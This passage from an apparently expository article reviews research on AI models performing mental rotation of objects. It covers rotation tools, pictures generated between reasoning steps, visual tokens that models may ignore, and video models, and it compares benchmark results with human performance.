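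GPT-5.2 got 50% of the problems right without the tool and between 50% and 62.5% in ten runs with it. The best of those runs had only five more correct answers than the attempt without the tool. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 45% to 52% with the tool.

The remaining errors come mostly from choosing how to turn the objects. In one variant, GPT-5.2 could also reset the objects to a standard view, which put matching objects at exactly the same angle. Its accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, so it can compare two objects once they line up. When the task was only to turn one view of an object until it matched another, the system succeeded for 14 of 80 pairs in up to 12 rounds, while VGGT had succeeded for 41 of them in a single pass.

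GPT-5.2 also had trouble identifying which way an object had turned. Given two pictures 15° apart, it named the right direction and angle for only one of six directions. When the object had tipped down, it answered "up" because the top was visible. A model that makes this mistake can't get much from the tool's pictures, because it can't determine whether the last turn brought the object closer to the target. GPT-5.2 used the pictures to describe the shapes in words, for example as a flat block of four cubes with a fifth attached. Hayashi and Hirata never saw it confirm a match by turning one object into line with another.

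GPT-5.2 was also told to request pictures of a full 360° turn, so that it would only have to pick out the matching view. It scored 52.5% in a single run. This suggests it also struggles to find the right picture among many, although a full turn doesn't necessarily include the exact view it needs.

### Choosing the next turn

*RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) tested the choice of turns more directly. The model sees a target silhouette, an object's current silhouette and a shaded view of the object. At each step it picks one of six directions and a turn of 1°, 5°, 10° or 30°. It succeeds if, within 48 decisions, the overlap between the two silhouettes is at least 90% of the area they cover together.

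Twenty undergraduates did 20 tasks each and succeeded every time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, succeeded on 17% of the 100 tasks. The table also shows how often each chose a useful direction, meaning one in which at least one of the four step sizes would bring the object closer to its target orientation.

| Who or what chose the turns | Tasks solved | Turns in a useful direction |
|---|---|---|
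| Program that knows the remaining angle | 100% | 100% |
| People | 100% | 83.9% |
| Program that picks the largest overlap | 39% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 17% | 58.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% | 55.8% |
| Random choice | 0% | 53.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's choice of direction was barely better than random, which counts against Boris Power's claim that the model had ended people's lead in spatial reasoning. Ma and colleagues did not test the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

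The program that picks the largest overlap tries all 24 possible turns before each move, so it has a perfect image of each result. It still fails on most tasks because the match sometimes has to get worse before it gets better, which is also why hill climbing failed in Hamrick and Griffiths's comparison. People seem to allow for this. Ma and colleagues compared people and GPT-5.6-Sol at 211 identical positions. People's turns brought the object closer to its target while reducing the overlap 33% of the time, compared with 24% for the model. The model more often made the mistake of increasing the overlap while turning the object further from its target (19% of the time, compared with 11% for people).

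Feedback from earlier steps mainly affected how far the model turned the object. When Ma and colleagues removed the record of earlier pictures and turns, the share of 30° turns rose from 63% to 97%, and successes fell from 5 of 30 tasks to none. The share of turns in a useful direction hardly changed.

People may have had one advantage. Ma and colleagues made every object by stretching a flat icon into depth, and the target was always the icon seen from the front. Someone who did 20 tasks in a row could have noticed this and looked for the front view.

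### Pictures between reasoning steps

Some models can draw as well as write, so they can write a reasoning step, draw the result, look at the drawing and continue from there. Unlike models with an external tool, they have to produce accurate pictures themselves.

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generating or consulting images helps models solve problems that take one to five steps. In the task closest to mental rotation, the model is given a chain of flat shapes joined by hinges and must turn each hinge by a multiple of 90° so that the chain fills a target silhouette. The other tasks are paper folding, fitting shapes together, a sliding puzzle and Rush Hour, in which a car has to get out of a crowded car park.

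The pictures gave no reliable benefit. Versions of Gemini that drew pictures often did worse than those that reasoned only in text, and at five steps every model did no better than guessing. Errors in the pictures can add up quickly. If each picture has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%.

To see how much of the problem was bad drawing, Zeller and colleagues replaced the models' pictures with correct ones. Scores improved, so bad drawing was partly responsible. But on the hinge and paper-folding tasks, the Gemini models with correct pictures only matched their text-only versions. Correct pictures raised scores far above the text-only level only on the task of fitting shapes together.

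In Rush Hour, the researchers also compared the moves in a model's pictures with the moves in its text. Even among the easiest puzzles that a model solved, it solved about half only in pictures or only in text. When given the cars' positions and sizes as numbers, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people, so planning was not the main obstacle.

### Tasks on which pictures help

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, found clearer benefits. They trained BAGEL, an open model that generates both text and images, on worked solutions to seven tasks. Some solutions tracked the state of the problem with pictures, some described it in text, and some left it unstated.

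Pictures led to more correct answers on paper folding, following a bouncing ball, tracking objects that someone adds, removes or recolours, and working out an unseen side of a stack of cubes. They also helped with some questions about photographs of real scenes. They made no clear difference in mazes or in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.

Wu and colleagues explain the difference with an upper limit on how far a model's answers can stray from those of an ideal reasoner. In simplified form:

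error in the answer ≤ errors in the reasoning steps + errors in the imagined states

Each picture a model draws can introduce an error, so drawing one is worthwhile only if it makes the reasoning steps easier. How much easier depends on how much the picture reveals about the state of the problem and how much of that information the next step needs. In a maze, the next step needs little more than a position, such as "row 3, column 2", which text can state exactly, so a picture adds nothing useful. Even when BAGEL was trained on solutions that left out the position, probes could recover it from the model's internal activity.

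A stack of cubes is harder to describe in words. The text solutions wrote each view as a grid of symbols, and almost none of the views BAGEL wrote this way during its reasoning were correct. When it drew the views, they had the right shape more than half the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that models have seen many objects turn in videos but have rarely seen a turn written as a grid of symbols. However, about half of these questions asked for the side opposite one already shown, which only requires flipping the picture from left to right, so the score partly measures flipping rather than rotation.

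Wu and colleagues found a benefit and Zeller and colleagues did not, and training is a more likely reason than the choice of model. Zeller and colleagues asked existing models to draw, while Wu and colleagues first trained theirs on thousands of solutions in which a correct picture led to the next step. The type of task can't fully explain the different results, because both studies included paper folding.

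*ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAGEL, before any further training, answered 47.4% of 500 spatial questions correctly with text alone and 41.2% when it had to draw a picture first. Replacing its drawing with a correct one raised the score only to 42.0%.

Gu and colleagues then trained BAGEL in two stages. It first learned to restore about 270,000 altered images, some of them rotated or flipped. It then learned from 180,000 questions of nine kinds, including object rotation, with useful pictures in the solutions. On test problems that the trained model attempted both with and without a picture, it was right 31.3% of the time with one and 18.5% without. Its error rate was 67.8% when its picture had a serious defect and 47.4% when it did not. Both comparisons suggest that the pictures now affected its answers. But the model chose when to draw, so its attempts with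 pictures may have differed in other ways too.

The gain is doubtful on SpatialViz, the source of Hayashi and Hirata's rotation problems. Gu and colleagues report a rise from 13.0% to 33.2%, but the lower score comes from a version of BAGEL that reasoned in writing and often failed to give an answer. Without the training, BAGEL scored 33.6% when it answered directly. On MindCube, a test about how scenes look from other viewpoints, the improvement also appears in comparison with direct answers, with a rise from 34.7% to 60.4%, though the training data included similar questions.

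### Visual tokens that the model may ignore

Generating images is slow and takes a lot of computation, so some models insert a few visual tokens into the text instead. Training usually first makes these tokens resemble the internal encoding of a helpful picture, then grades only the text. Neither stage requires the model to use the tokens, and a model that ignores them can score equally well.

In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) tested four models that reason with both visual tokens and text. The tests took place in November 2026, and each model had about 7 billion parameters and was given 100 problems. The researchers recorded each solution, then removed, shuffled or replaced either the visual tokens or the written reasoning, and measured the probability the model now assigned to its original answer. In most cases, changing the visual tokens had little effect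 on that probability, while changing the text lowered it substantially.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the tokens, because the written reasoning may state the conclusion just before the answer. Disturbing that reasoning would then affect the answer even if the model had used the tokens to reach the conclusion. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a second test on one model, in which they disturbed the first block of tokens and let the model write the rest of the solution again. Only 15% to 17% of its answers changed, and its accuracy did not fall.

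Their remedy, AnchorSim, has the model predict each next word twice, once with the earlier visual tokens and once without them. Training then minimises:

distance from a teacher − λ × difference between the two predictions

The second term, weighted by λ, rewards the model when its tokens change what it writes. On its own, this term would reward even harmful changes. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model that also receives the correct answer, pulls the reasoning towards that answer.

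After this training, disturbing the tokens changed 29% to 37% of answers and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, so the tokens now affected the model's answers and helped it get them right. The average score on nine visual tests rose from 59.7% to 62.4%. It had risen more during the earlier training, from 48.9% to 59.7%, when the model could still largely ignore its tokens. Luo and colleagues give no separate score for rotating objects.

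### Videos of a turning object

A video model seems well suited to mental rotation, because a video of a turning object passes through the angles between its starting and final positions, as Cooper thought mental images do. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, call this step-by-step visual reasoning a "chain of frames". They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, and judged the video it produced.

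Veo 3 could solve some mazes and complete symmetrical patterns, but it did poorly at rotation. In one test, it was shown an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. It usually got changes of colour and size right. On rotations and reflections it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests it was making a consistent mistake, not just guessing.

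*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) also tested Veo 3, on rotations in the picture plane. The model handled some simple rotations but struggled in complex scenes. An inaccurate rotation often caused errors in the next part of the task, such as reading text or marking an object in the rotated picture.

*Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025) includes the test most like Shepard and Metzler's. Six video models received a picture of a shape made of eight or nine cubes and had to show the view moving 180° around it. They succeeded in 10 of 90 cases (11.1%). Veo 3.0 did best, but only on the simplest shapes. In some failures the shape fell apart during the turn, and in others the turn stopped at the wrong angle. The success rate of over 60% in the paper's abstract is Sora 2's average across all five kinds of puzzle, not its score on rotation.

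Some failures may be unavoidable, since a single picture can hide cubes at the back, and more than one shape might fit what is visible. The scoring also relied on the final frame, so a success doesn't show that the frames in between were right or that the model needed them.

These video models are more than a year old. *Orbia* (2026), a newer comparison, measures how well video models follow instructions to move and turn a camera in a scene. SolarWM-H3, which has no explicit 3D representation, scored 84 for rotation, while five models with one scored between 57 and 77. But turning a camera is easier in one respect than turning an object, because the model doesn't have to show the object's far side. The instructions also specify the turn, so the model doesn't have to work out which turn would answer a question.

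Generating video is also expensive. Zeller and colleagues paid $3.20 per Rush Hour problem for Veo 3.1, more than 60,000 times the cost of text from Gemini 2.5, and Veo 3.1 never did better than guessing.

### When images become a simulation

Images form a useful simulation only if they are accurate, the right action leads from one to the next, and the decision depends on what they show. In Hamrick's terms, accuracy depends on the state and the transition function, while the policy chooses the action. The third condition is easy to overlook because people normally use the pictures they look at.

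Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. Hayashi and Hirata's tool accurately pictured whatever rotation GPT-5.2 specified, but GPT-5.2 specified the wrong ones. Deng's instructions specified the rotation, but the video models did not keep the shapes intact. In Luo and colleagues' first test, even perfect images in the visual tokens would hardly have affected the models' answers.

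Each condition also needs its own test. Replacing an image with a correct one shows how much inaccuracy in the image reduces performance. Supplying the right rotation shows how much performance depends on choosing it, and disturbing the image shows whether the system uses it to decide. None of these studies ran all three tests on a single system that rotates objects.

The network by Khazoum and colleagues was just as accurate without its rotations, so even a system that passed all three tests might not need its images.
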